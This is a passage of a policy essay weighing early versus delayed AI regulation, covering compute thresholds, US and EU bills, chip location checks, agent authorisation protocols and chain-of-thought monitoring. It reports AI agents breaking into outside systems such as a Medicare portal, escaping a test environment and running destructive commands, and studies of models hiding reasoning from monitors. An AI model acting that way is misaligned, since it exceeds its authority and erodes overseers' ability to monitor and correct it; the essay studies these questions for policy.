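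| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | about 3 × 10²⁴ | about $5.6 million for the final training run |
| FRONTIER Act (2026), main duties | more than 10²⁶ | at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years, and revenue above $50 million |

V3's release shows that a fixed threshold becomes less effective as training costs fall. It doesn't show that SB 1047 would have let a danger through, because nobody had shown that V3, or the models it rivalled, could cause a catastrophe. Suppose the cost of training a model with a given ability falls to a third each year. A dangerous ability that first costs $100 million would then cost about $11 million after two years and less than $4 million after three. A $100 million threshold would cover the first developer to reach the ability but miss most of those that follow. That could still be useful, since the first developer gives everyone else some warning, but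 it wouldn't stop the ability from spreading.

An adjustable threshold is the obvious remedy, and the California report on frontier AI recommended one. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the June draft. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), it would let a new official in the Department of Commerce increase the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but nothing in the summary lets the official lower them. The official could therefore exempt companies that the law had covered needlessly. If a cheap model became dangerous, as people worried might happen after DeepSeek, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

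The European Union's AI Act was due to require developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to meet a long list of duties from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards explaining how to meet them were late. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, and moved the duties to December 2027. For AI inside products that the EU already regulated, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028.

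The delay is good evidence for the objection, because legislators had fixed the date before anyone knew what compliance would involve. It is also evidence against the common fear that early rules are nearly impossible to change. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the amendment took about eight months, far less than the original law. The same amendment banned AI tools that make intimate images of people without their consent, a harm that had become obvious in the meantime. Legislators revised the law as they learned more, much as Collingridge would have wished.

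However, the delay should only partly reassure supporters of early rules. Companies wanted it, and they are much better organised than the job applicants whom the systems will keep screening for another sixteen months without the promised checks. The delay is weak evidence of how fast the EU could tighten a rule that companies liked.

Similarly, Colorado's legislature passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, then postponed it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the US Department of Justice sued. On 14 May 2026, weeks before the law was due to take effect, the governor signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained that the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements.

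In both places the mistake did less damage than it could have, because companies never had to obey the original duties. But the delays also removed the benefit of acting early. Passing a law early and then postponing it until it is late has most of the drawbacks of both acting early and waiting, including the money that careful companies spent preparing for it.

### Who pays for an early rule, and who helps to write it

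Cochrane expects large AI companies to welcome regulation because it protects them. A developer may spend $100 billion on a model that competitors overtake in about six months, so it has a strong incentive to keep competitors out. He compares this with banking, where the industry knows more than its regulators and the rules end up helping banks. He especially fears a licensing system in which officials must approve each model before release. Chatbots are a means of communication, and he thinks a regulator would first check what a model says about politically sensitive subjects.

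That is a serious argument against licensing, but neither the June draft nor the FRONTIER Act would require a licence. A developer would have to publish a report on each new model no later than its release, and the government could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

There is little measured evidence of how AI rules affect cost and competition. The figure that industry uses most comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. If state laws hardly slow adoption, the saving would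 be much smaller. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, is a better guide because researchers could compare markets before and after it took effect in 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites and their outside technology suppliers. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers for European visitors fell by 15 percent. Small suppliers lost the most, and market concentration rose by 17 percent. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and half as many new ones arrived.

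These results support Cochrane, with two qualifications. First, the rise in concentration had mostly faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising. Second, the GDPR applies to almost every business that handles personal data, while the FRONTIER Act's main duties would fall only on companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. A start-up with $20 million would be exempt, so the law could hardly protect large developers from its competition. The GDPR is much more like the EU's AI Act and Colorado's original law, which both apply to ordinary firms.

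Large developers can also capture a rule by weakening it. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describes a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Washington, a draft of which Politico obtained. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo regular assessment by independent evaluators, whom they could pay directly. But officials who thought a model posed an imminent risk would have to persuade a federal judge to suspend it, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. Anthropic's bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

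A company can have honest reasons for wanting a judge involved, particularly a company the Pentagon had just labelled a supply-chain risk. Even so, Cochrane's general prediction holds up, since the company that would have to follow the rule is helping to write it. This doesn't clearly favour waiting, because if AI companies keep growing, they will have more money and more dependent customers in 2030, and the law they get then may suit them even better.

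Premature rules can also delay AI's benefits. Cochrane thinks vague fears held back nuclear power and, in Europe, genetically modified crops for a generation. In both cases, governments restricted the technology itself. A duty to report incidents takes some staff time but doesn't keep a useful product off the market, so the objection applies much more strongly to bans, licences and long approval processes.

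### Harms that have occurred and harms that have not

Cochrane groups AI with earlier alarms, including the population bomb and the exhaustion of natural resources, in which experts warned of imminent disaster and asked for money to study it. The evidence on jobs mostly supports him so far. He cites an American unemployment rate of 4.1 percent, and McAfee adds that software job openings have risen lately and that companies adopting AI are hiring faster than others.

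Brynjolfsson's group, however, has found in payroll records for 4.6 million workers that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has been shrinking by more than 4 percent a year, as Lichtenberg reports. Both findings can be true, because young workers in exposed jobs are too small a group to move the national figure. The payroll data don't establish that AI caused the decline, and Slok's five measures differ on what "exposed" means.

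The charge that AI's security dangers are imaginary has become harder to defend. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Business Today also lists hackers who used AI for largely automated espionage and coding agents that ran destructive commands on companies' live data. The incidents changed minds in Congress. Rep. Lori Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos persuaded her to back the June draft, according to the Institute for Law & AI. When the FRONTIER Act appeared in July, Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter, said in a release from Trahan's office that a leading AI system had escaped its developer's test environment that same week.

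None of these incidents killed large numbers of people or did billions of dollars of damage. As of December 2026, no one had observed the worst harms that advocates of early action describe.

| Harm | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI agents entering outside systems without authority | several confirmed cases, all during tests or training |
| Criminals and spies using AI for cyberattacks | confirmed |
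| Fewer jobs for young people in exposed occupations | a measured decline, with the cause in dispute |
| Mass unemployment | not observed |
| An attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to build | not observed |
| Lasting loss of control over an AI system | not observed |

How reassuring the last three rows are depends on how likely someone thought the harms were to begin with. If AI carried a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each year, three years would still pass without one 86 percent of the time. Someone who initially thought that level of risk and no risk at all were equally likely should now put them at 46 and 54 percent, a small change. Three years without a catastrophe are stronger evidence against the most alarming forecasts. At a risk of 50 percent a year, the chance of getting through all three is only one in eight.

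A rule can take account of this by requiring less evidence for a small burden than for a large one. The FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) does so. The government could suspend a model only over a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But a developer would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if it did no damage. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident. OpenAI would have needed to read its agents' records much sooner to meet that deadline in the Medicare case.

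### A ban on rules is an early commitment too

Some people who think AI rules are premature want a law against making them. In 2024 Thierer, by then at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed that Congress block most new AI regulation for a "learning period". In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

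A legislator who votes in 2025 for a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules has to believe that no state will find a useful rule before 2035, or that other state rules will do more harm than the useful ones do good. If nobody knows enough to write the right rule, it is hard to see how a legislator could know that. A moratorium also prevents experiments that legislators might learn from. Applied consistently, the principle of permissionless innovation would let states try out laws, as it lets companies try out products.

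Supporters of a single national rule reasonably answer that one state's experiment also affects people in other states. A developer can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas, so the strictest large state may end up setting policy for the whole country. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, pointed out at a Washington panel on 1 December 2026 that state laws can also conflict. Some require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports Schruers's view that such conflicts burden small businesses most.

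Temporary bans on regulation can also outlast their reasons, because bans, like rules, gain supporters who benefit from them. The term "learning period" comes from American space law. In 2004 Congress stopped regulators from setting safety rules for passengers on private spacecraft, at first for eight years. Congress has since extended the ban several times, and it now runs until 2028.

After the Senate vote, the Trump administration tried to restrain the states without new legislation. An executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate to oppose a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared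 a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Attempts in Congress then became narrower, though not always shorter.

| Proposal | State rules it would bar | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | most rules specific to AI | ten years |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | laws aimed at the development of AI models | three years |
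| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | new duties on developers in risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | no end date |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | only laws weaker than the federal one | full text not yet published |

On 16 June, 203 state legislators wrote to Congress to oppose the three-year version. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among them. Fiefia, who signed the letter, was still criticizing the provision in December, when he told the Washington panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

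By Collingridge's test, though, the July bill is in one way worse than the June draft, which Fiefia disliked. It bars states from a smaller area but does so permanently. The states would have regained their powers automatically under the June draft unless Congress acted again, whereas under the July bill they would regain them only if Congress acted. Legislators who can't tell whether a ban is wise can at least choose whether a mistaken one would end without further action.

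The July bill could also leave a gap between the end of state laws and the start of federal rules. It gives officials 180 days to write the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and agencies often miss such deadlines. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that favours independent audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far in a statement archived by Capitol Releases, but it wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

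On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would set a federal minimum, overriding weaker state laws and leaving stricter ones in place. States could still pass stricter laws, an option that advocates of early action worry about losing. The industry would gain much less, because companies would still face different rules in different states, and courts would have to decide which of two dissimilar laws is more protective.

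### Congress in December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead with her revised bill without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the original and has not accepted the changes. More than two dozen members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety.

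These majorities are not enough to pass an AI law against determined opposition. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support the bill. President Trump could then veto it. Because of that possibility, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* for a light-touch law that both sides could accept. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House, including at least 31 Republicans, and 67 in the Senate, including at least 11 Republicans.

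As of 4 December, there was still no consensus on what an AI law should contain. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" among the leading proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Lawmakers had not agreed on whether a federal law should override state laws. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

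For most of 2027, the United States will probably follow something close to Cochrane's policy at the federal level, whether or not Congress agrees with him. The states will keep experimenting. California and New York already have laws on frontier AI, and Fiefia, who has since won a seat in Utah's Senate, plans to reintroduce his bill there next session.

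## Safeguards built into chips, protocols and models

Engineers decide on some safeguards without waiting for Congress, when they publish a protocol, finish a chip design or choose how to train a model. These decisions are a good test of premise 4, that people already know enough to choose useful safeguards, because outsiders can check whether a design works. In late 2026, engineers were still deciding how AI agents should prove their identity, whether AI chips should report their location, and how much effort to put into keeping models' reasoning readable.

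### Identity and logs for AI agents

An agent that books a meeting or searches a company's files has to send requests to other programs. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common format for these requests. A client inside the AI application sends a request to a server, a small program that handles access to the calendar or database. The server carries out the request and returns the result.

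The first version of the protocol, dated 5 November 2024, had no standard way for a server to check whether a client was allowed in. Model Context Protocol (2025) lists an authorisation framework as the first change in the version dated 26 March 2025. The framework is based on OAuth, which lets one website use a person's account on another. The user logs in to a service they trust, which gives the client a token to show the server, so the client never learns the user's password.

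The gap lasted 141 days, but it did less harm than it might have because many early servers ran on the user's own computer. The designers already had the knowledge to fill the gap, so premise 4 was true of authorisation before the protocol existed. OAuth 2.0 dates from 2012, and in January 2024 Chan and colleagues proposed in *Visibility into AI Agents* that agents carry identifiers and that somebody log what they do.

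Getting the details right took longer. Under the March rules, a malicious server could obtain a token meant for another server. In June 2025 the Model Context Protocol began to require clients to name the server each token is for. In November it made it easier for clients to request permissions a few at a time, as they need them. The July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) forbids clients to reuse their credentials with a different authorisation service and starts to phase out the method of registering new clients that the framework had recommended 16 months earlier.

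This is close to what Collingridge advised. The designers made mistakes, found them within months and corrected them. They can keep doing so because every request now includes the version of the protocol it uses, and every server must list the versions it supports. Deprecated features stay for at least twelve months to give developers time to switch. The repair to Internet routing was far slower.

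But publishing a new version doesn't change the servers already running, and nobody has a full count of those. In 2025 the security company Astrix examined more than 5,000 open-source servers and found that 8.5 percent used OAuth, while 53 percent relied on long-lived keys, which a thief can use for much longer than a short-lived token. These figures somewhat overstate the problem. Under a 2025 draft of the Model Context Protocol, authorisation is optional, and servers that run on the user's own machine should take their credentials from its settings instead, so some of the 53 percent were following the rules. Astrix also counted published code, so a server that nobody uses counts as much as one with a million users.

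An authorisation token shows that a user gave a client some permission, but not which agent acted or which model it was running. Since July 2026 the standard has recommended, but not required, that clients identify themselves with each request, and the client supplies the name itself. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South and colleagues (2025) propose adding separate credentials to OAuth for the user and the agent, plus a signed statement of what the user has delegated. A hospital could then see that a request came from a particular doctor's agent, and that the agent may read appointment times but not order drugs.

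Adding such credentials to the format later should be easy, since the July version has a field for optional extensions. Persuading thousands of server owners to turn away agents without credentials is harder, because an owner who does so loses business until most agents have them.

The protocol's Logging feature shows the risk of fixing details too early. It was in the first version and sent a server's status messages to the client. In the July version, the protocol's makers advise new developers not to use it and recommend OpenTelemetry, a general standard for recording what software does. They also explain how to attach a tracking number to a request so that investigators can match records from several machines. A 2025 law requiring agents to use the Logging feature would now force companies to maintain a design that its makers are abandoning, but a law requiring companies to keep adequate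 records for a year would still make sense.

The best objection to agent identity is that it mainly constrains agents that access services in the intended way. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal exploited a weakness in the site. An identifier would have helped Services Australia only if OpenAI had attached one to all its agents' traffic, including test traffic. An agent with valid credentials can also do damage if it obeys malicious instructions hidden in a document. And identifiers that tie every request to a person would let companies and governments record what people ask their agents to do, a privacy risk that Chan and colleagues acknowledge. These are reasons to identify the agent's operator by default and the user only where the task requires it, as it would for the hospital.

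### Location checks on AI chips

Although Congress is unlikely to pass a general AI law soon, it is close to requiring one technical safeguard. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (plausibly 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, or about 4 percent of the world total. Nvidia has called the known diversion insignificant.

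A location check relies on the speed of light. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a "landmark" server in a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

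A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a server in Singapore, could respond to it in as little as 3 milliseconds. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from the server, would need at least 38. A chip's owner can delay the response to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the response arrive before the minimum time.

A location check fails if somebody extracts the secret key that a chip uses to prove its identity. A cheap computer in Malaysia could then pose as a chip that is actually in Shanghai. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider this the main security problem. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by physical quirks of its hardware, which are harder to copy than a key. Their method identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy,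 but only in small tests.

The safeguard comes in several forms, which take very different amounts of time to introduce.

| Form of verification | Time before it can start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit data centres | almost none | expensive, and owners must let them in |
| Software check on existing chips | about a year | somebody may extract the key |
| Secure processor fitted beside existing chips | 1 to 3 years | an attacker may detach it |
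| New circuits inside the chip | 2 to 5 years | earlier chips lack them |

The two longer estimates come from Scher and Thiergart. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes the faster methods and suggests combining them, with inspectors visiting when the software detects something odd. The software can only check chips that are switched on and connected, so it can't check those in transit or in a warehouse. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites reports that a major change to Nvidia's chip architecture takes three years from design to rollout.

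Software that checks a chip's location is cheap to add even after the chip is sold, because it reuses a feature the chip already has. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the probable cost of setting up a check and running it for several years at less than $1 million. Nothing suggests that it would have cost much less before the chips were sold, so the software itself doesn't fit the claim that acting early is cheaper. But it depends on an earlier design choice. Nvidia had given its chips a way to prove their identity so that customers could process confidential data, and nobody had planned to use it for location checks.

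Safeguards that need new circuits will be missing from every chip sold before those circuits are ready. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, conclude that because lead times are long, research on these features "cannot be purely reactive". If the world's stock of AI computing power doubles each year and the circuits take three years to reach customers, the stock without them will by then be eight times today's total stock. If work starts a year later, it will be sixteen times today's.

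Those older chips would soon be a small share of the total. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the H100, released in 2022, already brings in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue. Within a few years, the gap would matter little for tracking most of the industry's activity. It would matter for much longer to a government worried about the smallest stock of chips that could train a dangerous model, because the older chips will still do everything they can do now.

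### The Chip Security Act

Congress has chosen the first, easier kind of requirement. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to establish where exported AI chips are. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) says companies could comply through inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the bill was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill.

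Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to include the measure in the final defence bill. Both houses still had to pass that bill, but they have passed a version of it every year for half a century.

The industry's position on whether chips can be tracked changed quickly. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that can tell which country a chip is in. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that of course they could do it. Infobae notes that the company hasn't confirmed his account. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require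 some overseas cloud companies to use its software, which already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

This change followed reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer that US authorities are investigating over suspected smuggling. Very little of it came from new engineering. Sponsors already had a draft of the bill when the scandal broke, and Foster says the scandal increased his colleagues' support for it. This fits Chesterman's view that institutions change after a crisis. It also suggests caution about premise 4, because when a company says a safeguard can't be built, regulators may lack knowledge that the company already has.

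Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* reports, citing TechCrunch, that Nvidia's software sends no data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips by itself. A smuggler also has no reason to install it. Missing responses can still be useful, because an exporter who knows that 5,000 chips went to Malaysia can ask why only 3,000 respond. But location checks can't detect a Chinese company renting chips that are legally in another country, which Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* describes as a separate problem from smuggling.

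Opponents of the Act worry most about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares it to the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls that the US government proposed in 1993. Officials would have held a copy of the keys. A researcher found a flaw in the chip the next year, and the government gave up the plan. The comparison is weak for a simple location check, which gives nobody a key to the customer's data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying the bill doesn't require a kill switch or anything else that hinders a chip's operation.

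The comparison with Congress's wiretap law is stronger for laws that could follow the Chip Security Act. A clause in the Act can't stop a later Congress from adding requirements. Foster plans to propose a law next year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. Anyone who stole or misused the power to issue those licences could shut down data centres. The wiretap law also expanded after it passed, and attackers later used the access it had created.

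Foreign buyers might take the same view. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that compulsory tracking would make American technology look like an instrument of the US government. China's cybersecurity agency had already questioned Nvidia about back doors, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Nobody has measured how many sales chipmakers would lose as a result. But according to O'Gara and colleagues, a seller who can prove where its chips are may be able to keep selling to countries that Washington would otherwise cut off. A delay-based check can be made deliberately imprecise to protect privacy, because enforcing an export rule only requires knowing which country a chip is in.

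More ambitious hardware safeguards would require the same chip to run a company's AI and check that the company was obeying the rules. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect such mechanisms to have flaws that would take a major effort to repair, which could mean replacing millions of chips. They suggest putting the verification in separate equipment outside the chip, which specialists could design solely for that purpose. If they are right, a government that ordered complex new circuits in 2027 might wait years for them and then find that they could be bypassed.

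### Reasoning that people can read

The third safeguard is the chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that leading AI models write in ordinary language before they answer or act. It already exists, though developers didn't build it for safety. A person or a second AI system can read it and may notice a plan to cheat on a test before the model carries it out. An agent's reasoning can also show what it was trying to do, which may not be clear from a log of its actions.

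*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), written by some 40 researchers from companies, universities and government, argues for protecting the ability to monitor the reasoning that models write out. It gives two reasons why this text is informative. First, some tasks are too long for a model to work out internally. A model passes information through a fixed number of layers for each word it produces, so when one step depends on the results of many others, it has to write down earlier results and read them back. Second, models often write out their reasoning even on easier tasks, because they learned from human writing.

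The subtitle of their paper calls this "a new and fragile opportunity". Developers increasingly reward models for correct final answers, whether or not the text leading up to them is intelligible. They may also train the reasoning itself to look helpful or harmless, which may make it reveal less about how the model reached its answer. New designs could replace the text with strings of numbers that nobody can read. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how well monitoring works, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

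In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that training at the scale used at the time had not noticeably reduced monitorability. But in September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

Developers choose with each new model whether its reasoning will be readable. The choice takes effect at once because all of a developer's customers get the same model, whereas a protocol has to spread through an industry. But a developer that lost readability could restore it only by retraining. If the better models of 2028 reason in numbers, the developer might also have to return to an older design and accept a weaker product while its competitors kept the newer design.

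Some of the loss may be recoverable. OpenAI's December evaluation found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power to run, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Accepting that tax might be sensible for a bank that uses an agent to approve loans, but probably not for a company selling millions of cheap chatbot answers.

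The main objection is that a model's written reasoning may not be its real reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints about the answers in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time on average. A monitor that misses most of what matters could be worse than none if it leads people to release a model they would otherwise have held back.

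METR answered part of this objection later that year. The hints in such tests are usually so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. When METR made the hints complicated enough to need working out, the models nearly always wrote out their reasoning. Readable reasoning therefore seems most useful for catching elaborate plans, which could also do the most damage, but it is poor evidence that a model has no bad tendencies at all.

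A well-meaning rule could easily make things worse. Suppose a legislature, alarmed by published examples of models reasoning about deception, required developers to eliminate such passages. The quickest way to comply would be to train the reasoning to look harmless, which Korbak and colleagues advised against. Premise 4 is true of one measure and false of a similar one. Researchers know enough to say that developers should test for monitorability and report the results, but not enough to say what a safe chain of thought should look like.

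### Where acting early is cheaper

The safeguards differ most in how long they take to arrive and in what happens if the design turns out to be wrong.

| Safeguard | Time to take effect | Can designers correct a mistake? | Harm if the design is wrong | Cheaper early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation and identity for agents | months to specify, longer to reach old servers | yes, with a new version | some wasted work, and old servers stay insecure | somewhat |
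| Location check in software | about a year | yes, with an update | false confidence, perhaps lost sales | hardly |
| New security circuits in chips | 2 to 5 years, then years of replacement | seldom, once the chips are made | a flaw in every chip until it leaves service | yes, if the design works |
| Readable reasoning | already present | only by changing how the next model is trained | misplaced trust in monitors | probably |

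The argument for adding location checks to chips now has to rest on the smuggling they would prevent in the meantime. For agent protocols, the format is easy to change at any time, but updating the servers is harder, so acting early saves more work as the number of servers grows. The protocol's designers could have saved some of that work by including OAuth from the start, though they would still have had to correct the details.

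New circuits look like the best case for early action because they are expensive to add later, but the damage from a mistake weakens that case. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 units now and has a 40 percent chance of being needed, in which case it would prevent 5 units of harm in the meantime. Adding it later costs ten times as much because it means replacing working chips. Under the rule for choosing when to act, early action is worthwhile if the design has at least a 24 percent chance of fitting the problem. If an unneeded or flawed circuit would do 20 units of damage while it remained in use, that threshold rises to 60 percent. Given what Baker and colleagues say about on-chip security, few people could claim that much confidence about a complex mechanism today.

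These figures support early research and prototypes more than an early mandate for circuits. The research has to start years ahead, and a prototype that fails can be thrown away. A buyer who can wait for the next generation of chips also avoids the tenfold cost.

Readable reasoning is an unusual early safeguard, because acting early means keeping a feature that models already have. Developers don't have to predict which dangers future models will pose, and they can drop the precaution with the next model if they find it unnecessary. But keeping reasoning readable reduces performance, and the benefit goes mostly to people other than the developer. A company that would keep its models' reasoning readable if its competitors did the same may therefore stop once one of them pulls ahead.

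## Preparing governments and developers to act later

Developing prototypes of new chip circuits, without yet requiring anyone to use them, is a middle course between acting early and waiting. In April 2026, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a similar course for AI policy as a whole. Their strategy, which they call radical optionality, is for governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the institutions, information sources and legal powers they would need to regulate well later.

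Preparing to act later partly answers the objection that nobody knows enough to write the right rules. But governments and companies that have prepared may still not act when doing so becomes expensive.

### The case for radical optionality

*Radical Optionality* rests on four assumptions.

1. There is a real possibility that within ten years somebody will develop "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
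2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring or how society can best manage them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight will take years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock rely on others to defend the ten-year forecast, so someone who thinks it is hype has little reason to accept their plan. The need for some oversight has become harder to dispute since April. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that at a September event, the US vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Yet at the same event, the administration presented an accord in which the companies accepted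 outside audits.

The assumption about lead times is partly right. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's AI safety law in December 2025, and a registration portal for developers opened within 11 months. But an office can open before it has staff who can judge whether a developer's safety tests are any good. Winter and Bullock think hiring is the most important part of the work, and private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. In "Radical Optionality", a 2026 episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock discussed the danger that European regulators will write precautionary rules without the expertise to enforce them.

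Most of the measures in *Radical Optionality* collect information. Developers would publish their plans for managing risk and send more sensitive details, such as internal test results, to a government agency. Auditors would later check whether the plans were adequate and whether developers followed them. A whistleblower law would protect employees who warn officials of a serious danger even when their employer has broken no law. For example, it would probably have been legal to release a model that can find thousands of unknown software flaws.

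Governments would also test models themselves, hire more experts than current rules require, and write voluntary security standards to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights. They could make those standards a condition of government contracts. Legislatures would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition, which would have avoided the problem with SB 1047's fixed threshold.

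Winter and Bullock think these measures would barely slow innovation, because taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Their best example is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed. They estimate it would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details, but no company objected to the basic idea. The government still abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

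The word "radical" refers to the budget. In the newsletter *Import AI 456*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) quotes Winter and Bullock's view that governments should spend "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping options open. They argue that even a 95 percent chance of wasting the money would be acceptable. A $1 billion programme with a 5 percent chance of helping is worthwhile if the help would be worth more than $20 billion, which is a small sum compared with the stakes of an industrial revolution.

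But the same arithmetic would justify almost any safety measure, including the strict licensing that Winter and Bullock reject. They avoid that conclusion by treating lost innovation as the only downside large enough to matter. Their case therefore depends on the burden being small, but nobody has measured it. They accept that audits cost companies more than reports do, and that reporting rules could become burdensome if legislators design them badly.

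### Too much power, or too little

Libertarians might reply that an agency built to regulate AI will look for AI to regulate. Winter and Bullock admit they can't rule this out, but they expect elected politicians to supervise the agencies, and they argue that powers to gather information are hard to abuse. Clark supports all their recommendations but doubts this reply. He warns that a determined government can make a power much more forceful than its drafters imagined. The American wiretap law, which regulators later extended to the Internet, supports his warning.

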